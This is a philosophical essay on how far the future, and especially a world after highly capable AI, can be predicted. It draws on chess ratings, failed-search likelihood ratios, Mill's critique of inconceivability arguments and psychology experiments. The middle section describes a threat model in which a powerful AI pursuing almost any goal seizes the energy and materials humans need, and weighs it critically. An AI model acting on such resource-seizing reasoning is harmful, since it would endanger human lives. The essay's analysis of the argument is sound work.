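The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

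He reasons that to predict an invention, a person has to say what it is, which amounts to inventing it. The prediction would therefore always come too late.

American patent law comes close to treating a description as an invention. According to the legal scholar Seymore (2025), the inventive process in theory begins when the inventor has a complete mental picture of the invention and ends when the inventor either builds it or describes it in enough detail for a skilled person to build it.

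But "enough detail" is a demanding standard that most predictions don't meet. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that "an engine that uses steam" is not yet an invention, because it leaves out how the engine uses the steam and whether it works well enough to be worth having. Pickens, in *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, cites a report that the wheel dates only from about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals. The hard part was attaching a rolling cylinder to a platform that doesn't turn with it. A Stone Age forecaster who said that people would one day move heavy loads on something that rolls would have been right without inventing the wheel, because the forecast leaves out how to attach the platform.

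MacIntyre's argument therefore rules out predicting an invention's design, but not predicting what it will do. Leonardo da Vinci had seen birds fly, so he could expect human flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane. Good likewise defined an ultraintelligent machine only by what it could do.

Some kinds of invention seem to arrive almost regardless of who is working on them. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly cites a history of the light bulb that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Their designs varied, but all of them produced light from electricity. Kelly concedes that inevitability is hard to prove, since we would have to rerun history and get the same result. The wheel is also evidence against a general rule. According to the report that Pickens relays, archaeologists think it was probably invented only once, in one place.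 The claim that electric lighting was likely by 1900 is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that every useful device will arrive on schedule.

Someone can have a finished invention, or describe one perfectly, and still get its consequences wrong, and an aftermath consists largely of consequences. The wheel example leaves this out. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* goes further and proposes as a law that nobody can predict the long-term impact of inventions. This is too strong, since anyone who saw an early light bulb could have guessed that people would stay up later.

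Inventions are only one source of surprise in MacIntyre's chapter. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book, lists three others: people can't be sure of their own future decisions, they often hide their plans from each other as players do in a game, and some events are pure accident. MacIntyre contrasts these with what remains predictable, including schedules, statistical regularities and the ordinary workings of nature. Two strangers who agree to meet at noon next Thursday will usually both be there, though neither can predict what the other will think about on the way.

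### The moves of a better player

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to any future in which people learn things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed Vinge's idea into an argument about agents more capable than the forecaster. Suppose a woman could predict every move a chess champion would make in any position. She could then make those moves herself and play as well as the champion. If she doesn't play that well, she can't predict all the champion's moves.

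This argument is valid, and it holds even if she predicts the moves by running a chess program on her phone, because she and the phone together then play as well as the champion. But it proves only that she will fail to foresee *some* moves. When the champion is in check and has only one legal reply, any beginner can predict it. She could even predict most moves and still rarely predict a whole game. If she has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each move correctly, independently of the others, her chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent.

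Yet she can predict the result very well. Chess players have ratings, calculated from their past results by a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. At a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who understands nothing of the stronger player's strategy can expect about 99 points from a hundred games at that gap.

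Spectators can predict that the champion will win because they know the rules, how good she is, and that she is trying to win. Unpredictable moves alone are no reason to expect a win, since a man who picks his moves by rolling dice is even harder to predict than the champion, and he will lose. If the champion is playing her six-year-old nephew and wants him to enjoy himself, the ratings are no guide to who wins.

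Prediction depends more on knowing the goal than people may notice. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that the universe will probably become less predictable over time, because technology lets intelligent beings affect more of it, and the things they can affect are harder to predict. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to make its next closest approach to the sun on 28 July 2061. Ćirković and Walker think people in 2020 should have been less sure of this date than people in 1945 were of the comet's return in 1986, though both dates were 41 years away and astronomers' methods have improved since 1945. Their reason is that by 2061, many more governments and companies may be able to knock the comet off course.

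They find the same pattern in climate forecasts. Climate scientists use five stories about how society might develop this century, and their results differ more between stories than between physical models. People's choices about policy and technology are thus a larger source of uncertainty than the physics of the atmosphere. Ćirković and Walker extend this to beings as far above us in intellect as we are above apes. People could understand a world run by such beings about as well as apes understand ours.

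They are right about the climate, but their general premise needs a qualification, because intelligent control often makes things easier to predict. On a January night, the temperature of a heated bedroom is easier to guess than that of the garden, because someone has set the thermostat to 19 degrees. If a space agency were assigned to keep Halley's Comet on its present orbit, and were able to, the forecast of its return in 2061 would be even more reliable. Control makes an outcome harder to predict when the forecaster doesn't know what the controllers want, or when several of them want different things and nobody knows who will prevail. Both are likely in an aftermath like Vinge's. A forecaster who knew the goal of a single dominant agent could predict a good deal about the result without knowing how the agent would achieve it.

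### What no amount of cleverness changes

A forecaster can predict some things without knowing anyone's goals. For example, a chess spectator knows from the rules alone that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however good the player is.

The laws of physics support similar predictions outside chess. Energy is conserved, so nobody can get more work out of a fuel than the energy it releases. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 34 million joules, enough to lift a one-tonne car about three and a half kilometres. A brilliant engineer may get closer to that height than a poor one, but neither can exceed it with that litre. Ćirković and Walker rely on a limit of this kind despite their doubts about prediction. They say that even at close to the speed of light, a probe would take more than 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, which holds regardless of who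 builds the probe or why.

Limits like these rule out some outcomes but are not enough to predict which of the rest will happen. Nobody can use conservation of energy to work out whether the car will go up a mountain or stay in the garage. Forecasters also tend to mistake a limit of present technique for a limit of nature. Malthus was right that a finite planet can feed only a finite number of people, but farmers in his day were nowhere near feeding that many, and he could not tell how far off they were. Physicists may also have to revise what they now regard as a law. This is unlikely for conservation of energy, which has survived a very large number of tests, but more likely for a rule inferred from a few decades of engineering.

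### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

In chess, the result is easier to predict than the moves. Some forecasters have claimed something similar about the future as a whole, which has led to a dispute about AI. Several people at MIRI seem to think AI is more than 80 per cent likely to cause human extinction this century unless the world pauses its development. Matthew Barnett, a critic who puts the risk below 20 per cent, complained in an online discussion that they rarely predict anything new that should happen before then. Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, saying that it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting and that nobody had given a good reason for the reversal.

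Nearer dates are certainly usually easier to predict, which supports Barnett. Forecasters predict the weather better three days ahead than ten, and the 1960 population equation did far better over its first thirty years than over the next thirty. Someone replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 though they can't predict the weather two months from now. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single value. The fair comparison is between the climate in 2040 and the climate in 2100, and the climate in 2040 is normally easier to predict.

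The result of a champion's chess game is easier to predict than the course of play, even when both predictions are equally coarse. Predicting that she will win means picking one of three possible results, while predicting her next move may mean picking one of thirty, so that comparison is uneven. Ćirković and Walker give an extreme example of an imprecise prediction: one of them boasted to a class that he could predict a hundred coin flips in a row, then predicted each time that the coin would land on heads or tails. Asking who will have more pieces after fifteen moves makes the comparison fairer, because that question also has three possible answers. It is often less certain than who will win, since a strong player may give up a piece on purpose.

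A later state can also be easier to predict than an earlier one on exactly the same question. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a one in two chance of decaying within a minute, but the chance that it has not decayed after an hour is (1/2)^60, which is less than one in 10^18. Small advantages can add up in the same way. If a player wins 60 per cent of games against an opponent, with no draws, betting on her in a single game is fairly risky, but she will win a match of 101 games about 98 per cent of the time.

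Another participant pointed out that chemists can often predict the stable final state of a reaction, although they can hardly observe its unstable intermediate stages. Barnett accepted the example but said that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium, and that he had seen no comparable reason to expect one after highly capable machines arrive. Even if there were an equilibrium, someone would still have to show that everyone would be dead in it.

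Chemistry also shows that knowing a system's stable final state is not enough to predict when the system will reach it. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, graphite is more stable than diamond, so in theory every diamond is turning into graphite. In practice the change is so slow that no owner will ever see it.

Barnett was less impressed by the chess example, in which nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a strong chess program, but everybody knows it will beat a human. He asked why we should assume that people and machines are in a game only one side can win, with all the people as one player and all the machines as the other. The machines might not want to win, or might not want anything. And "winning" could mean killing everyone or just ending up with more resources. These questions don't prove the comparison wrong, but no rules settle them for the future as they do in chess.

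The dispute comes down to how much the outcome depends on the path. Let T again be the crossing of the threshold and W some state of the world afterwards. Then

P(W given T) = the sum, over all possible paths, of P(path given T) × P(W given that path).

Suppose there are two equally likely paths. If W has a probability of 90 per cent on both, its overall probability is also 90 per cent, and knowing which path the world will take wouldn't improve the forecast. If W has a probability of 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other, its overall probability is 50 per cent, and a forecaster can't do better without learning about the path. So an end state is easier to predict than the path when nearly all the likely paths lead to it by the date in question. Forecasters also need some way of knowing that they do, such as a law or a record of similar cases.

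Yudkowsky does have an argument of the required form. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, so a sufficiently powerful machine would take what people need to live, whatever it wanted in the end. If so, the many possible goals would lead to much the same result. The argument is a serious one, but it assumes that the machine pursues some goal without limit and that nothing else is strong enough to stop it. Whether that is so may well depend on how people build such machines and how many they build, which are facts about the path. Until someone shows that the likely paths agree on those points, high confidence in a particular end state is hard to justify. (Whether anyone can test a theory that predicts only the end is a separate matter.)

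Someone who thinks only that such machines are possible and might be dangerous doesn't need anything so strong, and Barnett didn't dispute that view.

Nobody has watched another civilisation cross Vinge's threshold, so there are no similar cases to predict from. Farnam Street quotes Popper as saying that nobody can foresee how a unique process will develop just by observing it. He gives the example of a single caterpillar, which people know will turn into a butterfly because they have seen what became of others. Chemists, likewise, have run the same reactions many times, and chess ratings rest on large numbers of games.

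## What a failure to imagine something is worth as evidence

With no similar cases to go by, people try to imagine what lies past Vinge's threshold, and some who fail conclude that nobody will ever cross it. They reason like a woman who feels in her coat pocket for her keys, finds nothing, and concludes that the keys aren't there. She can be fairly sure of that, because her fingers would almost certainly have touched them. But if she lost an earring in a hayfield last summer and looks for it from the gate, failing to see it tells her almost nothing, because she wouldn't see it from there even if it were still in the field.

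A commenter on the Overcoming Bias blog post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* wrote that arguing from a failure to imagine something is "argument by failed search", with all the conditions that apply to such arguments. A *failed search* means looking for a way something could happen, or for a picture of it, and finding none. How much the failure counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the thing were real.

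### Three failed searches

Let d be the probability that a search finds something if the forecast is true, and f the probability that it seems to find something if the forecast is false. (People sometimes find a route that looks workable and isn't.) The likelihood ratio for a failed search is then

(1 − d)/(1 − f).

If d equals f, the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence either way. If d is close to 1 and f is small, the failure is strong evidence against the forecast.

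Suppose a man gives each of three forecasts a prior probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, before asking anybody about them. One forecast is that people will build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and he finds that nobody can describe the world afterwards. If the forecast is true, he should expect this failure, both for Popper's reasons and because nobody can foresee the moves of a much better player, so he gives it a probability of 95 per cent. But forecasters who are wrong about the machines can't describe that world either, so he gives the same failure a probability of 90 per cent if the forecast is false.

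Another forecast is that somebody will build a wooden tower two kilometres high. No engineer can tell the person judging the forecast how to do this. Engineers understand wood and tall buildings well, so if somebody were going to build such a tower, they could probably sketch it by now. He therefore puts the probability that they would fail to explain how at 20 per cent if the forecast is true and 90 per cent if it is false.

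The last is that somebody will develop a drug that doubles the human lifespan. No biologist can tell him how it would work, but biologists are still arguing about why people age. Even if the drug is coming, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody could explain it yet. If it isn't coming, he again puts that chance at 90 per cent.

| What the search failed to find | Probability of failing if the forecast is true | Probability of failing if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
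| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A picture of the aftermath | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| A route, in a well-understood field | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| A route, in a young field | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.0% |

The result for the tower forecast is easy to check by counting. Of 1,000 such forecasts, 100 are true and 900 are false. Engineers have no route for 20 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. So of the 830 forecasts without a route, 20 are true, or 2.4 per cent.

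These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Some hardly affect the result. If the man swaps the two figures for the missing picture, he gets 9.5 per cent instead of 10.5. The 20 per cent for the tower matters much more. Someone who thinks engineers haven't looked very hard, and puts it at 50 per cent, ends up at 5.8 per cent instead of 2.4. A sceptic and an enthusiast who disagree about a missing route are therefore mostly disagreeing about how likely we would be to know of a route by now if the thing were going to happen.

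How much a failure to imagine something counts as evidence depends on the date of the forecast as well as the field. If a tower is supposed to be finished next year, builders must already have plans and a site, so failing to find any is close to decisive evidence against the forecast. If the date is 2100, the engineer who will work out how to build it may not have been born. Cascio's complaint in 2009 that nobody was sure how a mind arises in the brain was thus a good reason to doubt that machines would think by 2010, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would within the century.

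Adding more searchers helps little if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten biologists look for a way the drug could work, each with the chances in the table, and all of them fail. If their failures are independent, the ratio is 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 0.31, and the probability falls to 3.3 per cent. But if they all trained on the same textbooks and lack the same piece of knowledge, one biologist's failure makes the others' failures nearly certain, so ten failures are worth little more as evidence than one.

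It is also easy to count the same failure of imagination twice. Many people who give a forecast a 10 per cent chance have chosen a low figure because nobody knows how it could come true. They count that fact twice if they then lower the figure to 2.4 per cent for the same reason.

### A contradiction is a different kind of evidence

If someone proves that a forecast contradicts a known fact, it doesn't matter how thoroughly anyone searched for a way it could come true. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number by showing that if you multiply any finite list of primes together and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. A forecast that someone will find the largest prime therefore has a probability of zero, even if a thousand people say they can imagine it.

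In practice we have to allow for mistakes. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that a contradiction is genuine, and would give the forecast a 10 per cent chance if it weren't. Her probability for the forecast is then 1 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, which is still far below what it would be if a well-understood field merely had no known route to the outcome. But if she gives Penrose's argument against thinking machines only a 20 per cent chance of being right, and thinks it would rule out the forecast, her probability falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

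An apparent contradiction can also rest on a failure to imagine an exception. The followers of René Descartes rejected Isaac Newton's theory of gravity because it conflicted with a principle they thought obvious, that a body cannot act where it is not. They reasoned correctly from this principle, but their only ground for believing it was that they couldn't conceive of an exception.

### Mill against Whewell and Spencer

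The philosopher John Stuart Mill used the Cartesians as an example in *A System of Logic* (first published in 1843). His main opponent was William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, who held that some truths are necessary and that people recognise them because they can't distinctly conceive the opposite. Nobody can imagine three and two making seven, for instance. Whewell thought such truths must rest on something stronger than experience.

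Mill answered that what people can conceive is largely an accident of their past. Someone who has always seen two things together finds it hard, and eventually perhaps impossible, to think of them apart. He then mistakes this habit for a fact about the world. Educated people had once refused to believe that anyone could live on the far side of the earth, because they could not conceive of gravity pulling upwards. Newton could not conceive of gravity acting across empty space, and supposed that a subtle ether carried it. Mill added that most scientists of his day still couldn't conceive of sunlight reaching the earth without a medium to carry it. Physicists abandoned the idea of such a medium in the early twentieth century.

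One of Whewell's own examples also counts against him. Chemists had recently discovered by experiment that elements combine in definite proportions, and Whewell wrote that once we know this law, we can't conceive of a world in which it doesn't hold. Nobody had known the law a few decades earlier, and its discoverer was still alive, as Mill pointed out, yet Whewell could no longer imagine it being false. Mill thought that nearly everyone else easily could. Chemists have since found solids, including an oxide of iron, whose proportions are not exactly fixed.

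Whewell replied that only clear ideas count. A beginner in geometry may see nothing absurd in two straight lines enclosing a space, because he doesn't yet have a distinct idea of a straight line. On this view, training enables the mind to see what is impossible. Mill better explained that a chemist has built the known facts into his picture of nature, so a theory that conflicts with them won't fit. The chemist thinks he is rejecting the theory because it is inconceivable, but he is really rejecting it because of the facts. Similarly, if an expert finds a forecast unimaginable because of facts she knows, she can usually state them.

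Herbert Spencer, another philosopher of the period, agreed with Mill that even axioms come from experience. But he still held that the ultimate test of whether a statement is true is whether its opposite is inconceivable. He argued that experience constantly shapes our minds, so anything we can't conceive must conflict with everything we have experienced. He admitted that the test sometimes fails, but said that people also make mistakes in logic and nobody gives up logic because of that.

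Mill asked why anyone should rely on a failure to imagine something as an indirect record of experience when they can examine the experience itself. They can then also judge how strong that evidence is, which varies a great deal. Every known metal sank in water until Humphry Davy discovered potassium, and every swan Europeans knew was white until they reached Australia. A failure to imagine something also does not always reflect experience. The Cartesians saw things fall every day with nothing visible pushing them, but they could not conceive of motion without a push, so they invented hidden machinery to provide it.

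Spencer was right that a fallible test can be useful, but to use one we have to know roughly how often it fails and on what kinds of questions. A smoke alarm that goes off once a month for no reason is still worth having, but its owner needs to know about the false alarms to decide how to respond when it sounds.

Mill also noticed that "inconceivable" had two meanings, and that people who argued from it tended to switch between them. It could mean that they couldn't form an idea of a thing or that they couldn't believe it. People could picture men on the underside of the earth but couldn't believe that the men would stay on. People can't picture the end of space, because when they try to imagine the last point, they see more space beyond it. What people believe can also differ from what they picture for a lifetime, as when educated people believe that the earth turns but still see the sun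 come up at dawn.

Mill's example most favorable to Spencer was that of two straight lines. We always fail when we try to picture them enclosing a space, and Mill thought this failure was good evidence that they cannot. His reason was that our mental images of lines closely resemble real lines, and we know this from long experience of comparing them. He likened this to using a photograph to study an animal we have never seen, which is safe only once we have learned that photographs are accurate. In the terms used above, d is high for simple shapes because we have tested our imagination against real ones.

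Even this case has a limit, because according to general relativity, two of the straightest possible lines can start from one point, pass on either side of a massive galaxy and meet again. Our practice with lines came from rulers and field boundaries, so it is no guide at that scale. Nobody has had any practice with aftermaths, because no one has ever imagined one and then compared the image with what happened.

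The Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton, who disagreed with Mill about a great deal, argued for the same conclusion. He said we can't conceive of dividing a piece of matter for ever, or of a smallest piece that nobody could divide, yet one or the other must be true. Mill wasn't sure even of that, since divisibility might belong only to our sensations and not to matter in itself. Similarly, over the next ten thousand years, either technology will at some point stop improving for good or it won't. I doubt many people can picture the world at the end of that time in either case, so being unable to picture one is no reason to prefer the other.

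### "I see none, so there is none"

Philosophers of religion have worked out the rule for failed searches in more detail while debating suffering that seems to serve no purpose. William Rowe argued in 1979 that such suffering is evidence against the existence of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out the inference behind his argument, which is that since no reason anyone has examined justifies allowing some terrible evil, nothing does. Philosophers call this a "noseeum inference", after biting insects in the American Midwest so small that campers can't find them in a tent even when they know the insects are there.

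Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, proposed a condition that such inferences have to meet, which he named the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. Someone is entitled to say that a claim appears true, based on the situation in front of her, only if she can reasonably believe that, given her faculties and how she has used them, the situation would probably be noticeably different if the claim were false. *Eyeballing Evil* explains that "appears" here means that the situation inclines her to believe the claim and that she takes the situation to be evidence for it.

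Failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have seen it if it were. A camper who looks round her tent and sees no badger can conclude that there isn't one, but she can't conclude the same about noseeums, which are biting flies too small to spot easily. She also has to have looked properly, and she can't rule out even the badger if she hasn't switched on her torch. Similarly, many people who call a forecast unimaginable have thought about it for less than a minute, so their failure to imagine it is weak evidence against it.

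Wykstra thought Rowe's inference fails the condition, since a God who knew vastly more than we do would often have reasons we couldn't see. Many of his critics accept the condition but think Rowe's inference meets it. They disagree with Wykstra about how likely we would be to see God's reasons if he had any, much as the sceptic and the enthusiast disagree about a missing route. The condition doesn't depend on religious belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, atheists and agnostics can consistently accept the claims of skeptical theism, the position that grew out of Wykstra's paper.

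Justin McBrayer objected that the condition is mistaken because good evidence often fails it. Suppose a man posts a letter on Monday and believes on Friday that it has arrived, since 99 in 100 letters do. He would have the same evidence if this letter had gone astray, so his evidence seems to fail the condition, even though his belief is reasonable.

In *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra and Perrine replied by restating the condition in terms of conditional probabilities, and argued that McBrayer's chief counterexample then fails. The letter example shows how such a restatement can help. Suppose the man posts only 500 of every 1,000 letters because he forgets the rest, and 495 of those he posts arrive. Of the 505 that don't arrive, he posted only 5. A letter is thus about a hundred times as likely to have been posted if it arrived as if it didn't, so posting is strong evidence of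 arrival. The original condition concerns what would be different if this particular letter had gone astray after he posted it. The conditional probability covers every way a letter can fail to arrive, and usually the reason is that he forgot to post it. With that change, Wykstra's condition comes close to the rule for likelihood ratios.

*Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* adds that even if our failure to explain certain evils isn't strong evidence against God, the evils themselves may be. The same distinction applies to forecasts. If someone can't think of anything that would make productivity grow faster, that failure is only weak evidence against an economic explosion. The productivity slowdown that Nordhaus reported is separate evidence, which doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine.

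Other critics say that the defence leads to general scepticism. If God may have reasons we can't see for allowing suffering, he may also have such reasons for deceiving us about whether a world exists outside our minds. A believer who can't rule that out doesn't seem to know much about anything.

The condition alone doesn't lead there, because it only requires an estimate in each case, and the estimate can be high for badgers and low for noseeums. The trouble comes from saying that our judgement is worthless over a whole subject. Some enthusiasts say this about the aftermath, usually to answer an objection. They can't then add that the aftermath will be wonderful or, as Vinge did, that progress in it will be very fast, because those claims depend on the same judgement.

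### Being able to imagine something

The opposite inference is that something is possible because we can conceive of it. Steffensen's (2015) doctoral dissertation gives inconceivability its own chapter and compares three models of its role as evidence. The two inferences need separate treatment because a person could be reliable when judging that something is possible and still fail to conceive of most possibilities.

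Stephen Yablo argued in 1993 that conceiving of something gives a person evidence that it is possible. By conceiving of something, he roughly meant imagining a world that one takes to make it true. He claimed that philosophers had found no serious alternative. *Modal epistemology made concrete* suggests that this may be exaggerated and lists several alternatives, including knowledge of the essences of things and knowledge of what would happen if circumstances were different.

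Peter van Inwagen drew a discouraging conclusion from Yablo's account. In a 1998 paper, he asks whether there could be transparent iron. It is easy to picture a scientist at a Nobel Prize ceremony holding up something that looks like a sheet of glass while everyone applauds her for making iron transparent. But as *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains, the same scene fits a hoax or a parody of the ceremony put on by scientists. To imagine transparent iron itself, a person would have to fill in enough detail to exclude these alternatives. That presumably means describing how iron's atoms could let light through, which hardly anyone can do.

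Van Inwagen called his scepticism about what is possible or necessary "modal scepticism". Vallicella, in *notes on van inwagen on modal epistemology*, prefers the name "mitigated" scepticism, because van Inwagen agrees that we know many everyday truths of this kind and has doubts about possibilities far from ordinary life. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, object that his argument assumes Yablo's account, and they raise two problems for that account. If they are right, van Inwagen's argument fails, but that doesn't make the scene at the ceremony any better as evidence.

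Most pictures of the far future resemble that scene. In a film about a superintelligent machine, the characters say it is superintelligent and look frightened. The writers don't have to know how it works or what ideas it would have. If a viewer finds the film convincing, that shows that a story can include such a machine, but it is very little evidence that a laboratory could build one.

Vallicella mentions a much safer way to learn that something is possible. If his cat has escaped into the garden, then it was possible for the cat to escape, because whatever is actual is possible. Human brains exist, so matter can think as well as a human does, even if nobody can explain how. Their existence doesn't show whether people can build something that thinks that well, or whether anything can think far better.

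Ease of imagination is a poor guide to probability as well as to possibility. *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* quotes the writer Will Wilkinson's reply to a columnist who called a certain political future "easy to imagine". Wilkinson said it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. The reader who wrote about failed searches warned that what we find easy to imagine depends on what we have been watching, particularly on television.

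Another reader gave an example of how quickly a person's ability to imagine something can change. Some people find it hard to imagine pouring water into a glass, turning the glass upside down and having nothing come out. Once they see a powder turn water into a gel within seconds, they can imagine it easily. The demonstration didn't change the probability that the water would stay in the glass.

### Why sounding absurd does not make a forecast likely

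People who know Mill's examples sometimes overcorrect and conclude that a forecast is probably true because it sounds absurd. They argue that many true ideas sounded absurd at first, and that anything true about the distant future is bound to sound absurd now.

Whether sounding absurd makes a forecast more likely to be true depends on how many false forecasts sound absurd too. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 forecasts about the distant future are true, and that all 20 sound absurd, but so do 900 of the 980 false ones. Then 20 of the 920 absurd-sounding forecasts are true, or 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent of all 1,000. Learning that a forecast sounds absurd therefore raises its probability only slightly, even though every true forecast in the example sounds absurd.

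The result depends on how many false forecasts sound absurd. If only 98 of them did, 20 out of 118 absurd-sounding forecasts would be true, about 17 per cent, and absurdity would be evidence in a forecast's favour. But anyone can invent an absurd forecast, so there is no reason to expect them to be rare. The example also favours absurdity by assuming that every true forecast sounds absurd. If only 15 of the 20 true forecasts in the original example did, an absurd-sounding forecast would be true 1.6 per cent of the time, less than the 2.0 per cent for forecasts in general.

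Memory makes the inference more tempting than it should be. People retell the story of a ridiculed idea that turned out to be right, because it makes a good story, and they forget hundreds of ridiculed ideas that were simply wrong. (How well the feeling of absurdity has done as a guide is a question for experiments and the historical record.)

It can still be fair to point out that true forecasts often sound absurd. Suppose a critic has lowered the probability he gives a forecast from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent only because it sounds absurd. If true forecasts sound absurd about as often as false ones, he had no reason to lower it and should return to 2 per cent, but he has no reason to go higher.

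The absurdity of a forecast is no reason to believe it. Suppose someone predicts that machines will run all the world's shipping by 2060, and then adds that every ship will sing opera as it enters port. The longer forecast sounds more absurd, but it can't be more probable, because whenever it comes true the shorter one does too.

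## How well the feeling of absurdity has predicted the future

### What picturing an event does to its judged probability

Forecasts often sound absurd because they are hard to picture, and psychologists have tested whether picturing an event changes how probable people think it is. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Carroll asked some of them to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than the others did.

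In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the championship the year before. Kitzmann and Mistele write in *The Availability Heuristic* that the team was the students' own, at the University of Pittsburgh. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to one of the major bowl games, prestigious matches that follow the regular season. But the two groups made similar predictions on a closely related question, the team's record for the season.

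Carroll also asked some students to explain why the imagined event might happen, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. He attributed the results to the *availability heuristic*, which is judging how common or probable something is by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining a victory speech provides no information about voters, so the difference between the groups can't have come from evidence.

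*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985, reprinted 2012) examined what happens when people find something hard to imagine. Students were told about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. In one version the symptoms were low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which most people have had. In the other they were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the unfamiliar ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

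The students gave lower estimates because an inflamed liver is hard to imagine, even though that has nothing to do with how contagious a disease is. Something similar may happen to a reader who tries to picture the world after a technological singularity and gives up.

Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that suggests a reason. The researchers asked some people to recall six occasions when they had been assertive, and others to recall twelve. Most found it hard to think of more than about eight. Those asked for twelve then rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had more examples. They seem to have judged by how hard the task felt.

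Imagining an event has less influence on people who already have a good idea of whether it will happen. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) gave 32 young adults a list of 46 everyday events, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Each person picked five that could plausibly happen to them in the next month and five that could not. They imagined each event three times, and each time rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen. The scenes became more detailed, but belief didn't change. In another experiment, with events people were unsure about, belief rose with repetition.

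The first of these experiments had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a rise of half a point, so it could have missed a smaller one. Still, the pattern makes sense. A man who has no bicycle and can barely ride one knows he won't go cycling next month, however vividly he imagines it. Nobody knows the world of 2150 that well, so people's judgements about it may depend more on what they can picture. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only events in people's own lives.

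Attempts to repeat this kind of research have had mixed results. The letter R is more common in third place in English words than at the start, but *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) found that most people think the opposite, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. A 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants confirmed the effect for a set of letters like R. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate a related finding, that people think of unlikely events in more abstract terms than likely ones. Their two attempts had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the original studies.

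Neither replication repeated Carroll's experiments, each of which had fewer than a hundred students. The closest support is a 2013 study by Szpunar and Schacter, cited by Garcia Jimenez and colleagues, in which repeatedly imagining future events made them seem more plausible. It is therefore fairly safe to say that ease of imagination can affect judged probability, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

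### Branches missing from a list

People also judge forecasts by listing the ways they could come true or fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice what is missing from such a list. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. The one in the study was for a car that won't start, and its branches included the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism. The last branch, "all other problems", was a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that covers everything not on the list, including every outcome nobody has thought of.

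People who saw the full tree estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged on each branch, and put about 8 in the catch-all. Other people saw a tree without branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have put those failures in the catch-all, raising it to about 47. They put only 14 there, and assigned most of the rest to the branches they could see, such as the battery. Experienced mechanics did better, but their catch-all still grew by only about half as much as it should have.

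*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found this error again, and again found it smaller among people who knew more about the subject. In another of the paper's experiments, people had to think of causes of failure themselves. Those who produced more causes gave the catch-all a smaller share than those who produced fewer, because producing many felt difficult and they took the difficulty as a sign that such causes were rare. Likewise, someone who looks for ways a forecast could come true may find several and still end up thinking it less likely than before.

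Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested other explanations, including the credibility of the tree. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, and so take a short list as a reason to think that little is missing. This would make some of the error reasonable, but not for forecasters who draw up their own lists.

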